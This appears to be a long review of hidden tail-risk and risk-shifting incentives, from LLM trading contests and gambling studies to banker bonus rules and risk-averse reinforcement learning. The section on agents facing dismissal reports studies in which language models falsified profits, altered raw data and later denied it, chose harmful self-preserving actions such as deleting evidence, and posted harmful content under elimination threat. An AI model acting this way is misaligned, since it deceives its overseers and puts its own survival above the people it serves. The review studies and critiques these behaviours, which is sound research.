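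The losses in Alpha Arena were large but not rare. Most models lost money within weeks, through some combination of leverage, fees and bad timing. A strategy with a hidden tail risk would have looked much better over the same period. A strategy that suffers one disaster a year on average has a 95% chance of getting through a 17-day season without one. An observer would have to watch it for about three years to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. Adding more models to the same season would do little to reveal the risk, because a market crash would probably hit many of them at once.

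Nof1 had each model state a price at which it would take its profit and another at which it would accept a loss, so a tail strategy can be visible in these plans before a loss appears in the returns. If a price is equally likely to rise or fall by small amounts, a trader who takes profits at 1% and accepts losses only at 10% will win ten times out of eleven. Over a few weeks, that record could look like skill. In its bitcoin trade, Claude did the reverse, with a possible gain of 2.8% and a planned loss of 1.5%. Someone with the full records could compare the planned gain and loss for every trade and check whether their ratio changed after a model fell behind.

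Plans to sell at a chosen price still understate the danger if prices fall too fast for the exchange to sell at that price. Leverage increases the loss, so an analyst would also need to calculate what each account would lose in a sudden crash, as an investor might do with a hedge fund's holdings.

A language model tested on a replay of a past crash may have learned in training what happened. ThinkAdvisor gives the example of March 2020, because the training data of today's models covers how markets moved that month. Invented price histories avoid this problem, but the results then depend on whether the invented crashes resemble real ones.

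The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests, according to ThinkAdvisor. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model was profitable in only two, so looking only at the winners would be very misleading. The blog's author, Jim Moran, considers most of these experiments too short and noisy to support firm conclusions.

Longer contests would help reveal rare disasters. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, a continuous test of trading agents in several live markets, partly because most earlier studies covered short periods and few assets. But developers replace their models often, so a model would probably be obsolete before it had traded for the three years needed to reveal a once-a-year disaster.

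## Language-model agents facing dismissal, elimination or ruin

If an operator will replace an AI agent after one more loss of any size, the agent may have little more to lose, like the owners of a nearly insolvent bank. To test whether this leads to risk-shifting, researchers would need to offer an agent a choice of bets and see whether the threat of replacement changes its choice. Two studies have put language models under such a threat, but they measured concealment and other misconduct as much as gambling. Two others measured gambling directly but did not threaten to replace the models.

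### False accounts under threat of dismissal

In the accounting experiment in *Survive at All Costs*, the models that faced dismissal after consecutive losses could also change the company's data files. Their instructions included a secret note that the board checked reports against the raw data but nobody monitored changes to that data. Each model worked through the same five years of accounts five times. The table shows how often each model reported a false profit.

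| Model | 2020 and 2021 (profit) | 2022 (loss) | 2023 (loss) | 2024 (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |

With so few runs, a measured rate of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%, so the experiment is too small to rank the models. But all four falsified some reports, and the total rose from 7 out of 20 in 2022 to 14 out of 20 in 2024.

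The models often changed the raw data to match. The company lost about $4.6 million in 2024, but in one run GLM-4.5 altered the files and reported a profit of $11,000. When the researchers later asked about the changes, GLM-4.5 admitted them and the other three models denied them.

This is concealment rather than gambling, much like a failing bank hiding bad loans from its examiners.

The experiment also had no version without the threat. The honest reports from profitable years are not a useful comparison, because the models had no loss to hide. A model might have falsified a loss even if its job was secure, perhaps because the secret note seemed to invite it. The threat probably had some effect, since DeepSeek and Qwen wrote about keeping their job in the published examples. In the only variation, the researchers warned the models that they would also lose the job if they acted unfairly.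 GLM-4.5 then stopped falsifying reports, but Gemini still did so in all five runs, DeepSeek in four and Qwen in one.

### How far to trust an "inner thought"

The same study introduced SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a threat such as public backlash or a better competitor. The system can obey the law and risk shutdown, or protect itself by causing harm, for example by deleting evidence of a privacy violation. The scenarios measure general misconduct and give no odds or payoffs, so a model that chooses harm isn't necessarily accepting more risk for a higher return.

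The researchers asked 20 models for two answers to each scenario, a "superficial" one for users and a "true inner" one that nobody else would see. GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its superficial answers and 92.7% of its inner ones. For Grok 4, the figures were 2.7% and 68.2%.

Five models chose harm in fewer than 3% of inner answers. One of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, never refused to answer. The other four (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and two GPT-oss models) refused between 32% and nearly 100% of the scenarios, which partly explains their low rates. But when Claude Opus 4.1 did answer, it chose the safe option about 96% of the time.

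The inner answers may not show what a model would do, because asking for both a public thought and a secret one encourages the model to make them different. When the researchers asked for a single answer, Llama-3.1-8B chose harm 4% of the time, compared with 46% in its inner answers, and Qwen3-8B chose harm 8% of the time, compared with 26%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking chose harm in 25% of its superficial answers but only 1% of its inner ones, which is hard to explain as a hidden wish to survive. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to discover a model's real thoughts.

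A model's description of its own gambling can also be misleading. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave persuasive accounts of its behaviour in a gambling simulation, but its risk scores did not match the size of its bets.

The altered accounts deserve more weight than the inner answers because what a model does is better evidence than what it says. The researchers also adjusted Qwen3-8B's internal activity along a direction they had linked to self-preservation. Weakening it reduced harmful choices from 9% to 3%, and strengthening it raised them to 29%. This suggests that something like self-preservation can influence the model's choices, although the effect was much weaker in two other small models.

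### Poker with fewer chips

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured gambling by having six models from 2026 play poker. Players normally started with 1,000 chips, and the *big blind*, a forced bet at the start of each hand, was 10. It recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand and how often it raised in the first betting round. When copies of the same model played each other, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered 18–23%.

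Rong and colleagues then raised the big blind in steps to 200 and, in a separate test, cut one player's chips to 500 or 100. Most models became more cautious in both tests. The share of hands that Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by about 5 percentage points with each increase in the blind. GPT-5.4 still played many hands but raised less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The researchers found no general "last-stand" response among models with few chips.

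However, a poker player with few chips has different incentives from the owner of a nearly insolvent bank, because a small stack limits gains as well as losses. Someone who bets their last 100 chips can win only 100 from each opponent. The models also faced no threat of elimination. In the published sample hands, players had exactly their starting number of chips even late in a session, so the game apparently restored every stack before each hand, even for a model that had lost everything.

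When the six models played one another, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of hands and Gemini, the most cautious, won 8.1%. Gemini won more chips per winning hand, an average of 163 compared with 130 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 won so many more hands that it collected about 4,000 chips from its wins per 100 hands played, compared with about 1,300 for Gemini. These figures leave out the chips each model lost, so they do not show that bold play gained chips overall. A developer who kept the model with the most wins would choose GPT-5.4 even if it had lost more chips than it won.

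### Elimination from a market for memes

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models under an explicit threat of elimination. On a simulated social network, the models chose which meme to post about a news event and where to post it. Popular posts earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or presented false claims as fact. The researchers told the models that offensive posts had a 30% chance of removal, which would bring a penalty.

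In the normal condition, an agent had to increase its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the pressure condition, it had to reach 50,000, was already losing, and faced elimination if its karma fell to 10,000. All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 15 percentage points. The share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61% for GPT-5.1 and from 30% to 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

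The harmful choice had a lower expected reward than the harmless one. Under the published reward formula, the best harmful meme for an event earned about 5,700 karma on average if it stayed up, compared with about 5,400 for the best harmless one. But the network had a 30% chance of removing the harmful meme, in which case the agent lost about 3,800 karma, so the meme was worth only about 2,850 on average. Like a hidden tail strategy, it usually gained a little more and sometimes lost a lot, but a loss this frequent would soon be noticed.

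Posting offensive content was also a poor way to avoid elimination. In the published example of the pressure condition, the agent has 13,240 karma, so one typical removal would take it below the threshold. An agent could reach the target in about seven rounds by posting harmless memes in the right communities, so unlike a bank gambling for resurrection, it could have saved itself without taking the risk. The agents did not know the exact payoffs and probably overestimated how much offensive posts would earn.

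Sakib and colleagues varied the instructions separately to find out which part of the pressure mattered. Three models each made 33 choices in every condition.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demand as much karma as possible | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Use threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Raise the target to 50,000 | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
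| Add an elimination rule in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Add aggressive wording to that rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, raising the share of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%. This is better evidence that a threat changes behaviour than the accounting experiment, which did not compare agents with and without a threat. But every harmful choice combined offensive content with a risky payoff, so it is unclear whether the rule made agents more willing to gamble or to misbehave. The label "harmful" was also broad, since the researchers judged 228 of the 380 such choices they examined to be merely edgy.

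When the models advised a client under the same pressure, they recommended harmful memes 9 percentage points more often than they chose them when playing for their own survival.

Rank also made little difference to how often agents chose harmful memes. In a tournament with a live leaderboard, agents in the top half chose them 37.2% of the time and those in the bottom half 37.8%. The three agents that chose the fewest harmful memes finished first. Two Gemma models, which chose them about 90% of the time, finished last and had the most volatile results. Their average gain per round was about 0.3 times its standard deviation, compared with 2.3 times for the winner, Qwen3-235B. Part of this gap may reflect ability, since the Gemma models had shown a weaker grasp of the news events when tested alone.

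Sakib and colleagues conclude that penalties did not deter agents, which chose harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. But harmful posts were much more likely to lead to a removal, so the choices after removals come disproportionately from models that often post harmful memes. The comparison therefore does not show how a removal affected any one model.

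### Slot machines and self-chosen goals

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied models that could go bankrupt but faced no rival or threat. Six models each started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet. They could stop at any point. Depending on the model, 0–3% of games ended in bankruptcy when every bet was $10, and 5–72% did when the model could bet between $5 and $100.

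Larger bets do not fully explain the difference. In another test, some agents had to bet a fixed amount each round, while others could bet anything up to that amount. Those that could choose wagered less per round but went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average across three models.

Much of the bankruptcy risk came from being able to change the bet after a loss. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when it had to bet $70 every round, in 5% when it chose one bet at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet each round. With a fixed bet it usually stopped after its first loss, but when it could choose each round it played for about 16 rounds.

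In a second game, the models could stop or choose among three bets that all lost money on average. Asking them to set their own profit target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, and the share of choices going to the most variable bet from 26–32% to 38–42%. Telling them to maximise their reward did not increase bankruptcies. A self-set target works like the cut-off in a contest, but the models raised their stated target during play in 25–37% of games with the target-setting prompt.

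The bankruptcy rate rose by about 25 percentage points for the four commercial models, but by only about 2 for the two open-weight models.

This study measures gambling but not risk-shifting, because the models bore all their losses themselves, in simulated money. Stopping immediately would have given the best average result, so the bankruptcies reflect poor decisions under the stated rules.

Newer models have replaced all six of these and the four in the accounting experiment. The evidence on models from 2026 is mixed. In the poker study, most became more cautious when they had fewer chips, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. But it chose harmful memes more often in the pressure condition of MemeEconomy, so its response to having few chips was a poor guide to its response to a threat.

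### An experiment with limited liability

These studies do not show that threats make language models shift risk onto others. The elimination rule in MemeEconomy led models to choose a riskier option, but that option was also worse for them. A direct test would keep the bets the same and change only who bears the losses.

In the open-weight version of Lee and colleagues' second game, the three bets paid 1.8 times the stake with probability 50%, 3.6 times with probability 25% or 9 times with probability 10%. All had the same average loss, so a preference among them reflected how much their payouts varied. But the most variable bet was a long shot, and the game did not include a hidden tail strategy.

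The menu below includes both. Suppose an agent manages a client's account, and the agent's score rises and falls by the same amount as the account. Under limited liability, the score cannot fall below zero, and the client bears any further loss. The last column assumes the agent starts with a score of 5.

| Choice | Possible results | Average for the client | Average for the agent with limited liability |
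|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 (always) | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced bet | +14 (50%) or −18 (50%) | −2 | +4.5 |
| Hidden tail bet | +5 (95%) or −135 (5%) | −2 | +4.5 |
| Long shot | −5 (95%) or +55 (5%) | −2 | −2 |

Researchers could test the agent with and without limited liability, and with a starting score of either 5 or 200. An agent starting at 200 could cover any of these losses, so limited liability would make no difference. The balanced and tail bets raise the agent's average score only when it has limited liability and starts at 5. An agent that took those bets mainly in that condition would be shifting risk to the client. If it gambled equally often in every condition, it might just be misjudging the bets. The long shot is a useful check because limited liability never makes it more attractive.

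In half the runs, the researchers could also threaten to replace the agent. This would show whether the threat makes a model gamble when its score gives it no reason to.

Researchers would need about 360 runs in each of the two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in gambling from 30% to 40%. The tests of individual instructions in MemeEconomy used 99. Each run should be a new conversation with a single choice, so that the model cannot chase earlier losses, and the researchers should vary the order and labels of the bets.

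Researchers should also check that the model can calculate expected value. In the slot-machine study, explicitly telling models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies that occurred when they could choose their own bet sizes. Some of the gambling may therefore have come from failing to use the odds rather than from responding to a bad incentive.

A further test could let the agent choose repeatedly and show the client a report after every round. The balanced bet and the tail bet are worth the same to an agent with limited liability and a score of 5, but the tail bet produces a good first report 95% of the time. If models preferred the tail bet only when they expected the client to review their record, that would be evidence that they chose it because its risk was easy to hide.

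## Pay and liability rules for bankers and fund managers

An agent whose score cannot fall below zero can profit from a bet that costs its client money. Many bankers and fund managers have worked on similar terms. Regulators and employers have tried to change those terms by delaying bonuses, taking them back after losses, capping them or making bankers pay part of a loss. Economists have also proposed contracts and contests that would discourage gambling.

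### Waiting for bad news

*Deferral* means paying a bonus some years after the work that earned it, and *clawback* means recovering a bonus after a bad outcome. Neither deters a banker or fund manager from taking tail risks unless the bad outcome becomes known before the deferral or clawback period ends.

*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank manager whose care at the start lowers the bank's chance of failing in every later year. Careful and careless managers look much the same at first, because most banks survive the next year either way. Each further year of survival adds slightly to the evidence of care, so a bonus that depends on survival rewards care more strongly if it comes later.

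But waiting also makes the bonus worth less, because the manager would rather have the money now and the bank may fail through no fault of the manager's. Suppose the bank's failure rate is 1% a year under a careful manager and 5% under a careless one, and the manager discounts future money at 10% a year. The table shows what a promised bonus of 100 is worth today, with all rates compounding continuously.

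| Years until payment | Value if careful | Value if careless | Gain from taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 89.6 | 86.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 46.3 | 35.0 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 22.3 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |

The reward for care is largest when the bonus is delayed by just under eight years, and it shrinks with longer delays. If carelessness could not cause a failure until the fifth year, a four-year delay would make the bonus less valuable without rewarding care at all.

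### An experiment with loan officers

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) tested several pay schemes on loan officers from Indian banks. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions on real applications for small-business loans. Each session included four loans that borrowers had repaid, one that had gone bad and one application that the original lender had rejected. The researchers already knew how the approved loans had turned out, so they could pay the officers for results immediately.

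Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a good loan, nothing for approving a bad one and 10 for turning an application down. An officer who cared only about this money would approve any loan that was more likely than not to be repaid. Other officers either earned a bonus for every loan they approved, or earned more for good loans but were penalized for bad ones.

The approval bonus raised the share of loans approved from 71% to about 79% and reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan. With the penalty, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that later went bad, although their total lending hardly fell. Profit rose by $149–176 per loan, on a median loan of about $6,400.

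Officers on the approval bonus also gave the same applications better risk ratings, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. A bank that relied on those ratings could end up with riskier loans that looked safer in its own records. The bonus alone would have encouraged officers to approve every application, but they did not. Cole and colleagues think the officers were concerned for their careers and reputations.

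In some sessions, the researchers delayed payment by 90 days. The delay gave no new information about the loans, so the test isolated the effect of deferral. When officers had to pay to read parts of an application, those on the immediate reward-and-penalty scheme bought about 1.2 more sections than those on the basic scheme. With the delay, they bought about 0.5 fewer. Deferral also weakened the harmful incentive, because loans approved under a delayed approval bonus were more profitable than those approved under an immediate one.

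The researchers imitated clawback by giving some officers 200 rupees at the start of a session, which they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers seemed to study applications more closely and approve slightly fewer, but the differences were not statistically significant. The stake was worth less than two hours' wages, so the result is weak evidence about a clawback that could take years of bonuses. The losses were also common and quick to appear, with more than 90% of defaults on such loans occurring within five months, whereas a strategy with hidden tail risk might take decades to fail.

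### How shareholders can undo a pay rule

The table above keeps the bonus fixed, but a bank can redesign its pay when the rules change. In the model by Hoffmann and colleagues, shareholders want managers to take too much risk because the expected government rescue of the bank's lenders lets the bank borrow cheaply. A deferral rule doesn't remove that motive. It works like a tax on pay, and it makes the bank safer only if it raises the cost of pay that encourages care by less than it raises the cost of pay that tolerates carelessness.

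A rule that delays bonuses moderately reliably increases a manager's care when other employers are competing for the manager. The total value of the pay package has to match what the manager could earn elsewhere, so a bank that wants more care has to pay later, when it has better evidence of how careful the manager was. Such a bank already meets the rule, so the rule adds costs only for banks that want less care, which have to change their contracts. If the manager has poor alternatives, the bank can also encourage care with a larger bonus, and the effect of a moderate rule depends on how quickly evidence of care accumulates.

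In the model, a long enough delay in paying bonuses always makes managers less careful. Encouraging more care takes a larger bonus, and a larger bonus costs more to defer. If the delay added a fifth to the cost of every bonus, it would add 10 to a bonus of 50 but 20 to a bonus of 100. Shareholders might then choose the smaller bonus and accept a less careful manager.

Adding clawback changes little, because a bank that has to wait four years to pay a bonus will already want to make it depend on four years of survival. The bank can also replace part of the bonus with salary, which the rule does not cover. Extending clawback to salaries would stop the bank from avoiding the rule this way.

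Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend higher capital requirements first, with moderate deferral as a supplement where regulators cannot raise them enough. If a bank has a constant failure rate, their formula for the value of the expected rescue to shareholders, per unit invested, becomes

(1 − k)λ/(r + λ)

where k is the share of funding that comes from shareholders, λ is the failure rate and r is the market interest rate. With r at 3% and an investment of 100, moving from a failure rate of 1% to 5% raises this subsidy by 35.6 if k is 5%, and by 30 if k is 20%. Quadrupling the capital requirement thus removes only about a sixth of the extra subsidy from carelessness. Capital rules address the cause directly, but a modest increase leaves most of the temptation in place.

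### Current deferral and clawback rules

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain adopted some of the longest deferral periods for bankers' bonuses, but it has since shortened them. Until October 2025, the highest-paid senior managers had to wait up to seven years for their full bonus, and up to another year before they could sell any shares it included. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the new minimum of four years, with the first payment after one year instead of three. The change became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*.

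The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) supports the four-year minimum with an internal analysis of how long bad decisions take to become apparent. In recent years, 70% of bad outcomes emerged within four years, but fewer than half within three.

Given those figures, paying deferred bonuses gradually looks less reassuring. Banks must now defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest. For a £1 million bonus, that is £468,000, down from £600,000 under the previous rules. If the bank pays a quarter of the deferred amount each year, only £117,000 remains unpaid after three years, when more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to emerge.

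Regulators also expect banks to freeze payments during an investigation, and a bank can reduce an employee's other unpaid bonuses even if they made the bad decision in a different year. Banks may choose to delay bonuses for longer. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, British rules have allowed clawback, the recovery of money already paid, for seven to ten years. But a gamble with a 5% chance of failing each year has only a 19% chance of failing within four years, and a 40% chance within ten. An analysis of problems discovered in recent years would also miss gambles that have not failed yet.

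The European Union's 2019 banking directive set the minimum deferral period for bonuses at four years, or five for senior managers of large banks. In the United States, a 2010 law required six agencies to write joint rules against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial firms. Four of them proposed a rule in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not join.

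The Commission adopted a separate clawback rule in 2022. It requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to recover executives' excess bonuses if the company corrects a significant accounting error, whoever was at fault. The recovery covers the three years before the correction. Under this rule, a manager whose hidden tail risk causes a huge loss could keep every bonus if the accounts were accurate.

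### Bonus caps

A bonus cap limits how much a person can earn from a gamble. Suppose a trader receives a tenth of any profit, up to a maximum bonus of 100. Profits above 1,000 then don't increase the bonus, so a long shot that might make 5,000 is much less attractive. The cap has less effect on a hidden tail strategy, which can raise the bonus slightly each year without reaching the limit.

Another argument for limiting bonuses is that banks bidding for the same staff drive up each other's pay bills and risk of failure, as Thanassoulis (2012) modelled in *The Case for Intervening in Bankers' Pay*. A limit on total bonuses as a share of a bank's balance sheet could help, but a strict cap could make failure more likely, because banks can cut bonuses after a bad year much more easily than salaries.

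In 2014, the European Union capped bankers' bonuses at the amount of their fixed pay, or twice that amount if shareholders approved. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found that banks offset the cap by raising fixed pay. They found no clear reduction in risk.

Shifting pay from bonuses to salary can weaken deferral and clawback. Suppose a banker earns a salary of 100 and a bonus of 200, and the bank must defer 60% of the bonus. If a bonus cap leads the bank to pay a salary of 150 and a bonus of 150 instead, the deferred amount falls from 120 to 90, although total pay is the same. Britain removed its cap in 2023, and the Bank of England expects its new deferral rules to help reverse the shift towards fixed pay.

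### Bankers who risked their own property

Deferral and clawback put a banker's pay at risk, but liability rules can also put other personal assets at risk. Under *double liability*, which applied to many American banks until the 1930s, the owners of a failed bank could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value.

Liability has to be large enough to change the decision. The insolvent bank in the earlier example owes 105 and has assets of 100, which a bet would turn into 115 or 75 with equal probability. Suppose its owners must cover any shortfall up to a limit L. For L between 5 and 30, playing safe costs them 5, while the bet earns them 10 or costs them L, an average gain of (10 − L)/2. Playing safe is better only if L is above 20. With a limit of 15, they would still gamble, even though they could lose more than under ordinary limited liability.

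Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used a change in marriage law in New England between 1867 and 1880 to study personal liability. Under the old law, marriage gave a husband control of much of his wife's property, and his creditors could take it. New laws protected the property of women who married after the change. A banker who married after the change therefore had less household wealth at risk than one who married before, even if both couples were equally rich.

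Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873–1878. These managers may have differed from the others in age or experience, but the effects were strongest where the law reduced a banker's liability most, which makes it more likely that the change in liability caused the difference.

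*Extended Liability at Early American Banks* finds that banks with double liability had more concentrated shareholdings, and that introducing double liability changed how much banks in New York and Pennsylvania borrowed relative to their capital. Large shareholders may have more reason to watch a bank's managers, but few investors may be willing to buy shares that carry double liability.

The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* argues for bringing back some liability of this kind. This would shift the cost of rare disasters from deposit insurers to shareholders. The Foundation prefers it to making depositors bear some losses, which can cause a bank run, as happened at the British bank Northern Rock. But shareholders could weaken the rule by moving property to relatives or selling their shares to people with little to lose.

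### Fees that fall as well as rise

A symmetric fee falls as much after poor performance as it rises after good performance. Unlike a one-sided bonus, it doesn't reward a manager who is level with the benchmark for a wider spread of results, because the fee increases and decreases cancel out on average.

American law already requires this symmetry when a mutual fund company charges a performance fee, which is then called a *fulcrum fee*. But the law does not extend to the bonus the company pays its portfolio manager, so investors can pay a symmetric fee while the person choosing the investments has a one-sided contract. Lee and colleagues cite a study of 1,087 funds that disclosed some information about bonuses. A bonus could be as large as three times the manager's base salary. The median manager was judged over three years, but well over 90% of contracts also based a significant part of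 the bonus on annual results.

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) explain in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* why paying a share of output can work better than paying a bonus for reaching a target. Suppose an employee receives 10 for producing at least 100 and nothing otherwise. An employee who expects to produce 50 can take a fair bet that ends at either 0 or 100, and earn 5 on average. A contract that pays a tenth of output gives the same average with or without the bet, so the employee has no reason to gamble. They prove that when an employee is indifferent to risk, has limited liability and can add such bets freely, a linear contract is best for the employer.

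This argument depends on where limited liability begins. If a manager receives a tenth of profits but pays nothing towards losses, the contract is linear only for profits, and the manager still earns slightly more from the tail policy in the opening section than from the safe one. A contract that was also linear for losses would make the safe policy much more attractive, but the manager would have to pay 10 after a disaster.

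Changing the fee formula may also not be enough if a good record attracts new clients. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models managers who give up profitable trades to take hidden tail risk, so that investors temporarily overestimate their skill. Impatient managers are more likely to do this. The paper proposes a long-term contract that adjusts the manager's payment dates according to cumulative performance. Investors still have to withhold some of the manager's pay long enough for the risk to matter, and screening out unskilled managers remains difficult.

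### Prizes for moderation and penalties for coming last

Gilpatric (2009) found in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* that penalising last place in a contest, as well as rewarding first, can help control risk-taking while preserving the incentive to work.

Suppose three equally able contestants have results that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 33% chance of coming first and the same chance of coming last. If one of them doubles the spread of their results, their chances of coming first and last both rise to about 40%. With a prize of 30 and no penalty, this raises their expected winnings by about 1.9. A penalty of 30 for coming last cancels the gain exactly, and a larger one makes the wider spread unattractive. Contestants still have a reason to make an effort, because it raises their chance of coming first and lowers their chance of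 coming last.

The penalty for coming last does little to deter a hidden tail strategy, and may even encourage one, as the Wuhan experiment suggested. Against two rivals using the safe policy, a contestant using the tail policy comes first 99% of the time and last 1% of the time, so the penalty would have to be about 99 times the prize to remove the average gain.

Hvide's proposal to give the top prize to the most moderate result could work better if most contestants behave safely. If the prize goes to the middle of three scores, a single contestant using the tail policy usually scores 1.05, which is too high to win. But if two contestants use the policy, the middle score is usually 1.05, so the safe contestant loses. Rewarding moderation can therefore protect a group from a few contestants who take a tail risk, but once most have taken it, the others have a reason to copy them.

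### What a person must have to lose

Rules that make people bear their losses work only if those people have enough wealth or future pay at risk. Suppose a fund manager keeps a fifth of any gain. The safe policy then pays the manager 0.20 each round, and the tail policy usually pays 0.21 but has a one in a hundred chance of disaster. To make the tail policy no more attractive than the safe one, a disaster must cost the manager at least 0.79, or about four rounds of ordinary fees. If the chance of disaster were one in a thousand, the necessary penalty would be 9.79, or about 49 rounds of fees. The necessary penalty grows as disasters become rarer, and a manager who has just started may have almost nothing to forfeit.

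For a deferred bonus to discourage risk-taking, the manager also has to care about losing it. An impatient manager places little value on a bonus due in seven years, and one who expects to be dismissed may not count on receiving it. Deferring a bonus in shares can encourage gambling at a nearly insolvent bank, because the shares will be worthless unless a gamble succeeds. People may also respond to pressures other than pay rules, such as the economic forces that Ben-David and colleagues say make distressed banks cautious.

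Finally, when the loss appears, someone has to identify the person responsible, which is hard if several people approved the decision or the manager left years earlier. Britain's Senior Managers Regime is meant to solve part of this problem by assigning responsibilities to named executives in advance, and the 2025 pay rules tie those executives' bonuses more closely to risk-management failures in their areas. To recover a bonus, a bank still has to connect the loss to that executive's decisions before the clawback period ends.

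## Rewards, tests and liability for AI agents

A bank can make a trader wait years for a bonus, but an AI agent has no bonus to lose and no savings to take. Its developer can instead rewrite its reward, change how agents compete for selection, and run it through thousands of simulated crashes before anyone relies on it. If those measures fail, the law can still make the developer or the user pay for the damage.

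### Training on the worst outcomes

*Risk-averse reinforcement learning* gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does, often by training the agent on CVaR. The usual method runs a batch of attempts, keeps the worst few per cent and adjusts the agent to improve on those. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) explains why this often fails. The method discards most of the data, so an agent trained on the worst 1% of a batch of 400 attempts learns from only four. It can also ignore early successes, because a successful attempt is rarely among the worst.

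They showed this in a simulated maze. An agent earned 16 points for reaching a target and lost a point for each step, up to 32. The shortest route passed a spot where, one time in five, a guard took away an average of 32 points. This route had the best average score, but a longer, unguarded route had the best CVaR. An agent trained on its worst 5% of attempts never learned the long route, although it took that route in up to half the attempts in some batches. In most batches, the agent had wandered in all of the worst attempts without reaching the guard or the target. Those attempts all scored −32, so the agent had no differences to learn from. Larger batches did not help.

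Greenberg and colleagues changed training in two ways. It began with all the attempts and gradually narrowed to the worst ones. A separate program also learned which conditions were dangerous and made them more common in training, for example by adding guards or raising the toll. To correct for this oversampling, each attempt gets a weight of p/q, where p is the real probability of its conditions and q is their probability in training. If a crash happens in one real run in 1,000 but one training run in ten, each crash counts for about a hundredth of an ordinary attempt. They never let a weight fall below one fifth, so training would give these crashes 20 times their true weight, which errs on the side of caution.

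The agent learned the long route when trained with both changes. With only the oversampling, it still ignored its successes, and with only the gradual narrowing, it learned the risky short route.

In a second test, the agent followed an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of drives. The new method reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of drives by 28% and avoided the rare accidents that an ordinary agent had. The standard CVaR method did worse on those drives than the ordinary agent, which was not trained to avoid risk. In a third test, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times in case demand surged, while the new one kept five and added more when needed.

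These were small simulations, and the largest network had a single middle layer of 32 units, but they show that oversampling is the part of the method that matters for hidden tail strategies. If a disaster occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none. In such a batch, the tail policy's CVaR is 1.05, higher than the safe policy's 1.00. Oversampling could make disasters common enough that the tail policy would score worse even on a plain average.

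The formula that made language models seek risk, (1/β) × ln(average of e^(βR)), favours caution when β is negative. With β at −0.1, the tail policy's value is about −54, or about −954 if the disaster's loss is 1,000 instead of 100, so a larger loss still lowers the value. Gao, Lui and Hernandez-Leal (2021), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets*, train agents on a different objective that ranks policies in the same order as the formula does when β is negative. They note that this kind of training has been proven to find the best policy only when the agent visits every situation infinitely often, which can't happen in a real training run.

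Developers can also build some caution into the agent. In *PPO-HRAP*, Duong and Huynh (2026) trained an agent to trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The agent's reward included a penalty whenever the portfolio fell further below its previous peak, and the penalty was larger when expected market volatility was higher. A hand-written rule also determined 60% of each position, and a neural network determined the rest. In a crisis with falling prices, the rule's position is a bet against the market worth 80% of the portfolio. Even if the network's output were to invest the whole portfolio, the combined position would still be a small bet against the market.

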